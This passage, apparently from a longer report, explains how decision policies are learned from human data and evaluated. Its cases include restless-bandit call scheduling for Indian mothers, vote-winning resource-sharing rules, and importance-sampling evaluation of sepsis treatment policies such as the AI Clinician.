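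The researchers then gave the imitator's plan to an exact optimiser that uses branch and bound. This method divides the possible plans into groups and calculates a limit for each group that no plan in it can beat. A good first plan saves a lot of work because the optimiser can discard any group whose limit is worse than that plan. For example, if the aim is to minimise cost and every plan in a group costs at least 110, the optimiser can discard the group if it already has a plan that costs 100, but has to keep searching there if its best plan so far costs 150.

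The optimiser found the best solution 6.7 times faster on average when it started from the imitator's plan. An imitator trained on a scenario with 10 missiles made the optimiser 4.6 times faster on other problems with 10 missiles and 9.5 times faster on problems with 20, so it also helped on problems twice as large as the one it had learned from.

In this arrangement, the imitator's mistakes slow the search but don't make the final plan worse, because the optimiser keeps searching until it proves its plan is within a tiny margin of the best. In tests on synthetic problems, the speed advantage disappeared once the starting plan was 12% to 88% worse than the best one, with the threshold depending on the problem and the kind of mistake.

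For the home-visit service, optimizing a score that counted only emergency admissions would still undo what the imitator had learned from the nurse about dying patients. The nurse's knowledge would have sped up the search without changing its result.

### Weekly calls to mothers in India

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends pregnant women and new mothers recorded health messages by phone. About 22% of them drop out within three months, so health workers also call some of the women to encourage them to keep listening. SAHELI, the project that helped decide whom to call, went live in April 2022. According to *Decisions and Deployment*, it had benefited more than 350,000 mothers by the time it ended in summer 2025. SAHELI is the only system in this section that ran as part of a real service.

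SAHELI treats the problem as a **restless bandit**. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In the classic bandit problem, a gambler chooses which of several machines to play, and the others stay as they are. In a restless bandit, the machines change whether or not anybody plays them. Each mother corresponds to a machine, and calling her is like playing it.

A mother counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The system estimates how likely each mother is to be engaged next week with and without a call, both if she is engaged now and if she isn't, which gives four probabilities per mother.

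Planning for all the mothers at once is computationally infeasible, because 2,000 mothers with two possible states each can be in 2²⁰⁰⁰ combinations of states. The standard approach, which Peter Whittle proposed in 1988, scores each mother separately. Her score, called the Whittle index, is the subsidy the charity would have to receive for each week it didn't call her to make calling and not calling equally good.

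If the charity looked only one week ahead, the index would be the increase in her chance of listening:

| Mother | Chance of listening without a call | Chance with a call | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 0.30 |
| B | 80% | 85% | 0.05 |
| C | 5% | 10% | 0.05 |

Mother C is the least likely to listen, but a call to mother A does the most good. Looking further ahead also counts the later weeks in which a mother keeps listening. The system ranks all the mothers by index, and the staff call as many as they can in that order. This doesn't always produce the best plan, but it is fast and works well enough to be the usual method.

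SAHELI estimated the four probabilities from past records and details such as age, income and language, and then calculated whom to call. It didn't imitate health workers' choices or experiment to find a policy. A later version trained its prediction model to produce good decisions rather than the most accurate predictions. Prediction errors do no harm for mothers who would never reach the top of the list, but near the cut-off even a small one can send a call to the wrong person.

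The reward was 1 for each week a mother was engaged and 0 otherwise. Listening is a proxy for health, and the researchers later ran a randomised field study to check whether the calls also changed what mothers did.

### Turning an instruction into rewards

That reward counts every mother's listening equally. Researchers learned from interviews with ARMMAN's staff that the system was giving similar priority to mothers at very different levels of risk. The charity gives a mother one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone. It considers listening less important for mothers with few points, because they usually have other sources of help.

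Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, developed WHIRL to change the rewards using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's decisions. Normally the expert would have to demonstrate those decisions, but nobody can consider thousands of mothers one by one every week. With WHIRL, a manager instead gives an instruction about whole groups, such as moving calls from mothers with a risk score of 0 or 1 to those with a score of 2 or 3.

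A program then edits the record of past calls. For each week, it moves calls from low-risk mothers to randomly chosen high-risk ones, as if the manager's instruction had been in force. The edited record serves as the demonstration. WHIRL starts with a guess at the reward for each mother in each state, calculates the Whittle indices, and estimates the probability that the resulting policy would make the calls in the edited record. It then adjusts the rewards to make those calls more likely, and repeats these steps.

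Standard inverse reinforcement learning methods became unusable with more than six mothers, because they have to consider every combination of the mothers' states. WHIRL avoids this by working with each mother's index.

Jain and colleagues applied the method to ten weeks of records from 2021, covering 2,127 mothers in Mumbai and 71 calls a week, then simulated the next ten weeks. In the simulation, the new rewards moved many calls to high-risk mothers, who listened more, while low-risk mothers listened less. Other instructions had the following effects on the groups they were meant to help.

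| Instruction | Change in calls | Change in listening |
|---|---|---|
| Move up to 30 calls a week from low-risk to high-risk mothers | +18% | +0.3% |
| Favour less educated mothers who don't own a phone: effect on less educated mothers | +25% | +0.4% |
| Same instruction: effect on mothers who don't own a phone | +54% | +1% |
| Favour mothers for whom a call makes the most difference | +260% | +11% |

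Most of the gains in listening were tiny. The exception came from the instruction that selected mothers by how much a call would help them. Only about 3% of mothers got calls each week, so even a large change in who got them couldn't affect a group's average much.

The researchers also tried writing the reward by hand. They gave low-risk mothers the same reward whether or not they listened, so that calling them would gain nothing, and kept the original reward for high-risk mothers. In the simulation, 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers had no chance of getting a call, although 710 calls over ten weeks would have been enough to phone each of them once. With WHIRL, only seven had no chance.

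The likely reason is that the hand-written reward still favoured the mothers who respond best to calls, while WHIRL learned from a record of calls spread at random across the whole high-risk group. The manager had asked for more calls to high-risk mothers but had not said how to divide them. The program's designers supplied that part of the objective by choosing to spread the calls evenly. Their choice seems fair, but another manager might prefer to concentrate calls on the mothers who benefit most.

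WHIRL can also depart from its instructions. In one test, the system tracked whether each mother had listened in each of the past three weeks. The manager asked it to move calls away from several groups, including mothers who had listened for two weeks and then missed one. WHIRL instead called that group more often, which may be sensible. Jain and colleagues suggest that the extra calls were aimed at preventing a second missed week, one of the situations the manager wanted to address.

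For this reason, the proposed system shows the manager a simulation of who would gain and lose calls under the new rewards. The manager can then approve those rewards or give a different instruction. How well this check works depends on how closely the simulated mothers behave like real ones.

WHIRL itself was still at the research stage in 2024. Later work looks for easier ways to state such priorities. *VORTEX* (2025) uses a language model to adjust the rewards for health calls in line with people's preferences. Its test simulated 800 mothers, with enough calls for half of them in each round, so calls were far less scarce than in Mumbai.

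### A rule that wins votes

ARMMAN's managers could set priorities for everybody, but people in other settings may not accept a single authority. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to find a way of sharing money that the people affected would vote for.

Groups of four played an investment game. In each round, one player received 10 coins. The other three each received a smaller amount, such as two coins, except in the equal version, where they also received 10. Each player chose how many coins to put into a shared fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule determined how it was divided.

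The researchers compared three familiar rules. Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others each contribute both of their coins. The fund then grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

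Each rule has a weakness. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so contributions fall over time as people rely on others to give. Paying in proportion to coins contributed encourages everybody to give but preserves the initial inequality. The last rule rewards poorer players for their effort, but the rich player in this example puts in five coins and gets back only 2.5, so they have little reason to continue.

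To look for a better sharing rule, the researchers first used behaviour cloning to train networks that imitated the players. These simulated players predicted how much a real person would contribute, based on what had happened so far. They voted according to how much each rule had paid them relative to their starting coins. A simulated player had about an 80% chance of voting for a rule that had paid it the equivalent of one extra round's coins. A reinforcement learner then adjusted the sharing rule to win as many simulated votes as possible.

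New groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a final paid game. The learned rule won 66% of votes against equal shares, 61% against payment by coins contributed, and 54.5% against payment by effort. In the most unequal games, the learned rule did no better than payment by effort.

The learned rule also based people's payments largely on the share of their own coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It therefore helped poorer players while penalising those who relied on others' contributions.

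Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the money as referees, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Players preferred the learned rule to the referees' divisions 62% of the time. The referees gave too little to poorer players who contributed generously. Because the referees had so little practice, the result is weak evidence of how the rule would compare with experienced policymakers.

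### Do the simulated people have to imitate real ones?

The closest comparison between imitation and self-play comes from another part of the 2022 study. The researchers replaced the players that imitated humans with players trained by reinforcement learning to earn as much as possible for themselves. They then trained a second sharing rule with these players, using no records of human play. The players and the rule both learned by trial and error, though this wasn't strictly self-play because the players were not copies of the rule-maker.

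When 736 new people tried both rules, 57% preferred the one trained with imitations of human players. The other rule gave most of the money to the three poorer players, who held most of the votes. But the rich human players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. When all players started with the same number of coins, the two rules were about equally popular.

Human data therefore mattered most when the players began in unequal positions. This fits the results from Overcooked, where an agent trained with a rough model of human play worked better with people than agents trained by self-play did.

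A policy designed without human players can end up far from what people would accept, as in a project called the AI Economist. Its simulated citizens gathered materials, traded and built houses, while a planner set their taxes. Both learned by reinforcement learning, and the planner's reward was productivity multiplied by equality. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, report that the planner taxed every income level at more than 50%, with rates of up to 80% for people on lower incomes. They doubt that voters would accept this. The plan may have suited the simulated citizens, but real people respond to taxes differently and may object for reasons that a simulation leaves out.

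### Keeping a common pool alive

Each round of the investment game began with a new supply of coins, but the supply of many real resources depends on what people did earlier. Overfishing, for example, leaves fewer fish to breed. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studied a game with this kind of resource.

Four players share a pool that starts at 200 units. In each round, the allocator gives player i an amount eᵢ. The player returns cᵢ to the pool and keeps the rest as earnings. Whatever the players return grows by 40%, so the pool becomes

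R(next) = the smaller of 200 and R − Σeᵢ + 1.4 Σcᵢ.

If everybody receives 50 and returns about 36, the pool stays full and each player earns about 14 a round. If everybody returns only 25, the pool shrinks by 30% each round while the allocator keeps giving it all out, and after ten rounds fewer than six units remain.

The researchers compared their allocator with a family of simple rules:

eᵢ = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/Σcⱼ.

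The first part gives every player an equal share, and the second gives each player a share proportional to what they returned in the previous round. The weight w was 1 for equal shares, 0 for proportional shares and 0.5 for a mixture.

To train the allocator, the researchers first trained models to imitate human players from several hundred earlier games. The allocator then practised in an economy of these simulated players, using reinforcement learning with the players' total earnings as the reward. The researchers then tested the allocator and the three simple rules with 160 new groups of four people, 40 groups for each.

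The table gives the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everybody earns the same, and the share of games that lasted all 40 rounds.

| Allocator | Gini coefficient | Lasted with at least one active player | Lasted with all four active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | About 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixture | About 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional shares | Just under 0.4 | 60% | None |
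| Reinforcement learning | Just over 0.2 | 65% | About 36% |

Inequality was low under equal shares and the mixture, mainly because everybody earned little. Proportional shares produced the highest earnings of the simple rules, but a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next. That player then had nothing to return, and so was out of the game for good. The learned allocator produced earnings about 150% higher than under proportional shares, with much less inequality.

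It gave more to the players who had returned the most when the pool was low, and shared more equally when the pool was nearly full. When it excluded players for keeping too much, the exclusion usually lasted only one to five rounds, and it then made them a generous offer to bring them back.

The clones predicted real people's results very closely, including those under the new allocator. This is good evidence for the simulation, because the clones had not been trained on games people played under that allocator. However, their training data did include games under many different values of w, the rules of the game never changed, and people could choose only how much to return.

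### The simpler rule that players preferred

The learned allocator used a memory of the whole game and was hard to explain. Koster and colleagues studied its behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that kept its main feature. They used the same formula as before but let w depend on the size of the pool:

w = (R/200)²².

When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone gets an equal share. At 190 units, w falls to 0.32, and at 180 it falls to 0.10, so the rule is almost entirely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The high exponent gives the pool time to recover, so that players who return to the game receive enough to take part properly.

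In a second experiment, the simple rule produced about the same earnings as the learned allocator and less inequality. The researchers then trained a new allocator on clones that had learned from 453 more groups. Players earned slightly more with this version than with the simple rule, but their earnings were again less equal.

When asked, the players clearly preferred the simple rule. They found it fairer and easier to understand, thought it encouraged cooperation more, and were more willing to play under it again.

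Part of this preference may come from how the researchers described the two allocators. They told players how the simple rule worked, but said only that the learned allocator aimed to make everybody as much money as possible. They kept the second description vague on purpose, and a fuller one would have been difficult, but the comparison can't separate people's opinion of a rule from the benefit of having it explained.

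The objective still had a limit, because the researchers chose total earnings as the reward and the allocator that earned the most was not the one people liked best. Reinforcement learning was most useful here for discovering an idea that people could then turn into a rule others could understand and discuss.

### Who was imitated, and who chose the goal?

The projects used human data in different places, and a person or group outside the learning system always supplied the goal.

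| Project | Source of the goal | What it imitated | How it found a policy | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour ward | Implicit in nurses' choices | Resource nurses | Imitation | Simulated ward with real nurses |
| Missile defence | Game designers' score | Successful players | Exact optimiser with an imitator's first plan | Training game |
| SAHELI | Charity and researchers | Nobody | Planning with probabilities from past records | Live service |
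| WHIRL | Managers' instructions | An edited record of calls | Planning with inferred rewards | Simulated mothers |
| Democratic AI | Players' votes | Players | Reinforcement learning | Games with people |
| Common pool | Researchers' choice of total earnings | Players | Reinforcement learning | Games with people |

In the two sharing games, imitation produced the simulated people and reinforcement learning produced the policy. This division works well when ordinary behaviour is easy to record but nobody is known to be an expert at making the rules. The learner can play as many practice games as it needs without experimenting on anybody, and a test with new people can reveal where the simulation was wrong.

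Tacchetti and colleagues describe a circular problem. Designers need good models of people to find a good rule, but people may behave differently under the new rule, and there is no data on that behaviour until somebody tries the rule. One solution is to start with a random rule, train models to imitate people playing under it, use those models to train a better rule, and repeat. In the investment game, about seven rounds of this produced a rule that was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

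Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that participants who know the system will learn from them could change their behaviour to influence the result. If relatives of home-visit patients discovered that frequent calls led to more visits, they would have a reason to call more often. Simulated families cloned from old records would not show this change. The review, whose authors include several of the researchers behind both sharing games, says that rules of this kind aren't ready for real decisions about wealth or public health.

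A home-visit service would also find patients harder to simulate than the players in these games, whose behaviour is a single number each round. SAHELI avoided some of this difficulty by predicting only whether a mother would listen the following week, which the phone system recorded automatically.

Voting would be difficult too. The players in the investment game tried both rules before they voted, and each game lasted only ten rounds. Patients can't live through the same illness twice under different visiting policies, and some of the sickest might be unable to vote at all. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting can favour large groups over small ones. Dying patients are a small group on most lists, so the service might need to guarantee them a minimum number of visits regardless of the vote.

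WHIRL's group instructions may be the easiest of these ideas for the service to adopt, though they would help only with problems that someone already suspected. For example, a manager who suspected that the nurses were overlooking quiet patients could ask the system to move five visits a week from people who phone often to people who never do. The old lists contain no example of such a policy, but the program could create one by editing them.

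## How can a policy be judged before its results are known?

Suppose the health service has two new policies for its Monday lists, one trained to copy the nurse and the other trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The service wants to know which is better before either affects a patient, but the two easiest tests are biased.

The service could count how often each policy agrees with the nurse's past lists. The clone will almost certainly score higher, because it was trained to match those lists. Any improvement on the nurse's choices would also count as an error. In Go, the self-play network predicted professionals' moves less well than the imitator did, but played better. Researchers still use agreement when they can't run a trial. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports how often a treatment policy chose the same action as the doctors, alongside measures of quality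 and safety.

Running both policies in the simulator has the opposite bias, because the policy that trained there has had many chances to exploit the simulator's mistakes. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) examined such simulated results for a policy that treats patients in intensive care. One real patient was recovering well with little or no medication, yet the policy restarted large doses. In most of the simulated futures, the patient then left intensive care while still on drugs to support blood pressure, which is clinically implausible, so a good score from that simulator would mean little.

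### Reweighting old records

**Importance sampling** uses old records of what happened to real people to estimate how a new policy would have done. It gives more weight to the cases in which people happened to act as the new policy would.

Suppose the nurse visits 25 out of 100 patients of the same kind, chosen more or less at random, and 20 of those 25 stay out of hospital. The new policy would visit all 100. To estimate its success rate, we count each visited patient as four and leave out the other 75, which gives 20 × 4 / 100, or 80%.

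Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the general formula for N records:

estimated value of π = (1/N) Σ wR,

w = product over all decisions of π(a | x) / π₀(a | x).

R is the total reward in a record, π is the new policy, and π₀ is the policy of the people who made the original decisions. With enough records, the estimate is right on average if people sometimes took every action the new policy would take and the records include everything that influenced both the decisions and the results. The home-visit files meet neither condition. If the nurse never visits quiet patients, there are no records of such visits to reweight, and if the nurse chose people who sounded unwell on the phone, the 25 visited patients don't represent the other 75.

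Long series of decisions cause a further problem because they leave few usable records. If the new policy picks a single action in each situation, a record counts only if the expert's choice matched the policy's at every step. Suppose they agree half the time and each record contains ten decisions. The chance of agreeing on all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so a database of 17,000 patients leaves about 17. If a fifth of patients die, chance alone will typically shift the death rate among those 17 by about ten percentage points.

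If a policy agrees with the experts on 90% of decisions, about 5,900 of the 17,000 records would count. Importance sampling can therefore be fairly precise for a policy that resembles the experts', but it gives little information about one that often differs from theirs. Over 26 weekly decisions, even 90% agreement would leave only about 6% of patients with a matching record, or 19 of the service's 300.

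A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This prevents a few huge weights from producing an impossible answer, but it introduces some bias.

### Results that exist for only some people

Sometimes the decision determines whether the result can be observed. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studies judges who decide whether defendants should wait for trial at home or in jail. Researchers can see whether a released defendant commits a crime, but not what a jailed one would have done if released. If an algorithm would release people whom the judge jailed, researchers can't tell from the records whether that would have been a mistake. Similar defendants who were released may be a poor guide, because the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the file.

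Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, and chance largely determines who gets which case. Researchers can take the 90 whom the lenient judge released, let the algorithm pick ten of them to jail, and compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the 80 whom the strict judge released. Both groups were actually released, so their outcomes are on record. The team's simulations suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. The method can't test an algorithm that releases people whom even lenient judges jail, because nobody knows what those people would have done if released.

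The health service knows about emergency admissions whether or not a nurse has visited the patient, but it may learn about a pressure sore or a low mood only when a nurse visits. If it scored policies by the number of problems found, those that send nurses where they already go would tend to score higher.

### The AI Clinician

These difficulties matter in treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they don't know the best doses for each patient.

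*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used offline RL to look for better doses. The researchers developed their system, the AI Clinician, with records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one American hospital. It sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

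The researchers then evaluated the policy on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, using deaths in hospital as the outcome because 90-day results weren't available. Weighted importance sampling gave the AI Clinician an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The policy would have used less fluid and given vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

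Earlier that year, Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, used records from the same original database to show how both kinds of evidence can mislead. They trained a similar policy and set aside 3,855 patients to test it. The table shows how many of those patients received exactly the treatment each policy would have chosen.

| Policy | Matching patients | Average stay, in four-hour steps |
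|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 25 | 3.7 |
| Doctors' most common choice in each state | 167 | 6 |
| All test patients, for comparison | 3,855 | 13 |

Few patients had received treatment that matched the policy being evaluated, and those patients had unusually short stays. One form of weighted importance sampling ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above every other policy. The only records that match this policy come from patients who didn't need either treatment, so most of those patients survived.

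The link between matching doses and survival was also unreliable. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for their learned policy, random doses and no treatment. In each case, patients whose doses were closest to the recommendation had the lowest death rate. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem right.

A simulator built from the records did even worse, estimating the learned policy's value at about 70. Later rewards were discounted, so even a policy under which nobody died would score only about 50 for an average stay.

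### The dispute over the evaluation

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) pointed out the same odd feature in the AI Clinician's own results, where giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 versions that its developers built. Jeter and colleagues argued that the evaluation spared the system from being judged on hard cases. When a very sick patient died despite good care, the death counted against the doctors, but it hardly affected the system's score if the system would have chosen different doses.

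They also built their own version, using data from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. In one example, it recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target.

The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the no-drug estimate covered only the healthiest patients, but said the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, since it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors did. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a small part of the data, and had singled out one patient.

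Those objections to the re-creation are fair, and the AI Clinician had not learned to withhold treatment. But a policy that doesn't withhold treatment can still benefit from a favourable selection of patients. Its score depends on the patients who happened to get the recommended doses throughout, and they may differ from other patients in ways the 750 states don't capture.

Komorowski and colleagues also reported that when their model simulated the doctors' policy, 22.47% of virtual patients died, compared with 22.5% of real patients. This shows that the model can reproduce the results of doses doctors usually give, but it is little evidence of what would happen under different doses. The developers wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and called for tests in practice.

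### When to start a second drug

Patients with septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, usually get a vasopressor called norepinephrine first. If that isn't enough, doctors may add a second one, vasopressin, but there is little evidence about when to start it. A later, narrower study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), used reinforcement learning to find a rule for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin.

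The researchers trained the rule on 3,608 patients in California and checked it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, while doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started the drug at a lower dose of norepinephrine, typically 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, the researchers found that the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the rule. For a patient with a 40% risk of death, a reduction of that size would lower the risk to about 35%.

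This is better evidence than there was for the AI Clinician. A yes-or-no choice is easier to match than 25 combinations of doses, and the results were similar across three outside datasets. The researchers also checked for associations that should not exist, such as a link between following the rule and dying in an odd-numbered hour, and found none.

Still, the result was no longer statistically significant with two-hour time steps or with equal weight on each part of the reward. An unrecorded factor could also explain the whole benefit if it changed both the chance of following the rule and the chance of death by a little over 45%. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, note that the data did not include when patients received antibiotics or whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection, both of which affect survival.

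Murray and colleagues also question the reward, which subtracted 20 for a death and added 1 each time the norepinephrine dose fell. On those two items alone, a patient whose dose fell in 21 hours before dying would still score above zero. They add that the study compared its rule with simple ones that start vasopressin late, so a simple rule that starts it early might have done just as well.

Another study of old records points to a different explanation for the benefits of starting vasopressin early. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) reports that, in that study, what mattered was how sick patients were when they started the drug, rather than the exact timing.

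Previous randomised trials give only limited support for starting vasopressin earlier. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes a 778-patient trial in which adding vasopressin did not reduce deaths overall. Among patients with less severe shock, fewer of those given vasopressin died, which is consistent with a benefit from starting it earlier.

A more direct test of when to start vasopressin is under way. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that switch policies every month. In some months they recommend adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and in the others they recommend waiting until 0.4. The researchers expected about 2,050 patients, enough for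 an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33.0% to 27.6%. The trial's registry entry lists it as active but no longer recruiting.

The trial compares two fixed thresholds for starting vasopressin. If the lower one saves lives, that will support starting the drug earlier, but it won't show that a learned rule, which also uses organ failure and time since the shock began, is better than a fixed threshold. Testing that would require some hospitals to follow the learned rule.

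### A policy's value and the value of its advice

Doctors would probably treat any such policy as advice, so its effect also depends on how they respond to it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) first evaluated a sepsis system on the records of 6,928 patients. Under weighted importance sampling, the system scored higher than the doctors overall. But its advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, and the doctors may even have done better with those patients.

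The researchers then gave 228 American doctors written descriptions of up to six complex cases each. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible treatment. The doctors saw one of three kinds of advice, chosen at random, in all but one of their cases.

| Advice | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed it | Optimal choices they actually made |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 47.1% |
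| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |

The single recommendation was often wrong, but doctors who saw it did much better than they would have by following it. When the advice was poor, many chose a similar but better treatment, and a few said it had made them think harder about the case. The improvement over no advice could be due to chance, but the improvement over "options to avoid" was statistically significant.

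So even a perfect estimate of a policy's value wouldn't show how much good it does when doctors or nurses use it. This experiment also has the familiar weakness of measuring quality by agreement with experts, and no real patients received the treatments.

### What a randomised test adds

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to policies at random. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, such as a flat voice on the phone. Researchers can then compare results directly, without reweighting them or guessing why experts acted as they did.

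In India, the maternal health charity ARMMAN can call only about 2% of mothers each week, so most have never had a call (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities*). Old records therefore contain little evidence about whom a call would help. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate and colleagues, 2022) reports a direct test of the restless-bandit system with 23,003 mothers over seven weeks. The system chose whom health workers would call in one group, the workers called mothers in rotation in another, and a third group got no such calls.

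The group served by the system had about 30% fewer drops in engagement than the other groups. Calling mothers in rotation made no clear difference compared with making no calls, which shows that the benefit came from choosing the right mothers and not simply from phoning more people.

Randomised tests can also compare ways of training a system. *Efficient Public Health Intervention Planning Using Decomposition-Based Decision-Focused Learning* (Shah, Suggala and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later field study favoured models trained to make good decisions over those trained to make accurate predictions.

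A full trial of a home-visit policy would need many patients to detect a small benefit, but the service could start with part of the list. Each week, the nurse could fill the first 30 places as usual, name 20 more candidates, and draw ten of them at random. Each candidate would have a 50% chance of a visit, whatever the nurse had heard on the phone. After a year, the service could compare 520 decisions to visit with 520 similar decisions not to. This would show what a visit does for people near the cut-off, but the service would learn nothing about quiet patients unless it included some of them in the draw.

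### Which outcome should count?

Researchers can test whether a proxy, such as listening to health messages, is linked to what people care about. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that listening more improves mothers' health behaviour. The argument over the AI Clinician was partly about a proxy too. Jeter and colleagues wanted the reward to include blood pressure, while Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments which improve such short-term measures can reduce survival. A trial that recorded both blood pressure and survival could show who was right about a particular treatment.

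Trials can't settle what people should want from a treatment. The vasopressin trial counts deaths within 28 days. ARISE FLUIDS, which compared early vasopressors with larger amounts of fluid in 1,000 patients, counted days alive and out of hospital over 90 days (*To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*, on the medical blog St Emlyn's). A treatment that kept more people alive but left many in hospital for months could succeed by the first measure and fail by the second. Neither measure covers how well survivors can think or look after themselves.

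Suppose the health service ran a perfect trial and found that a new policy prevented five admissions for every 100 patients, but left two more people to die in pain. The trial couldn't settle whether to adopt the policy, but people would know exactly what they were disagreeing about, provided somebody had decided beforehand to record pain.
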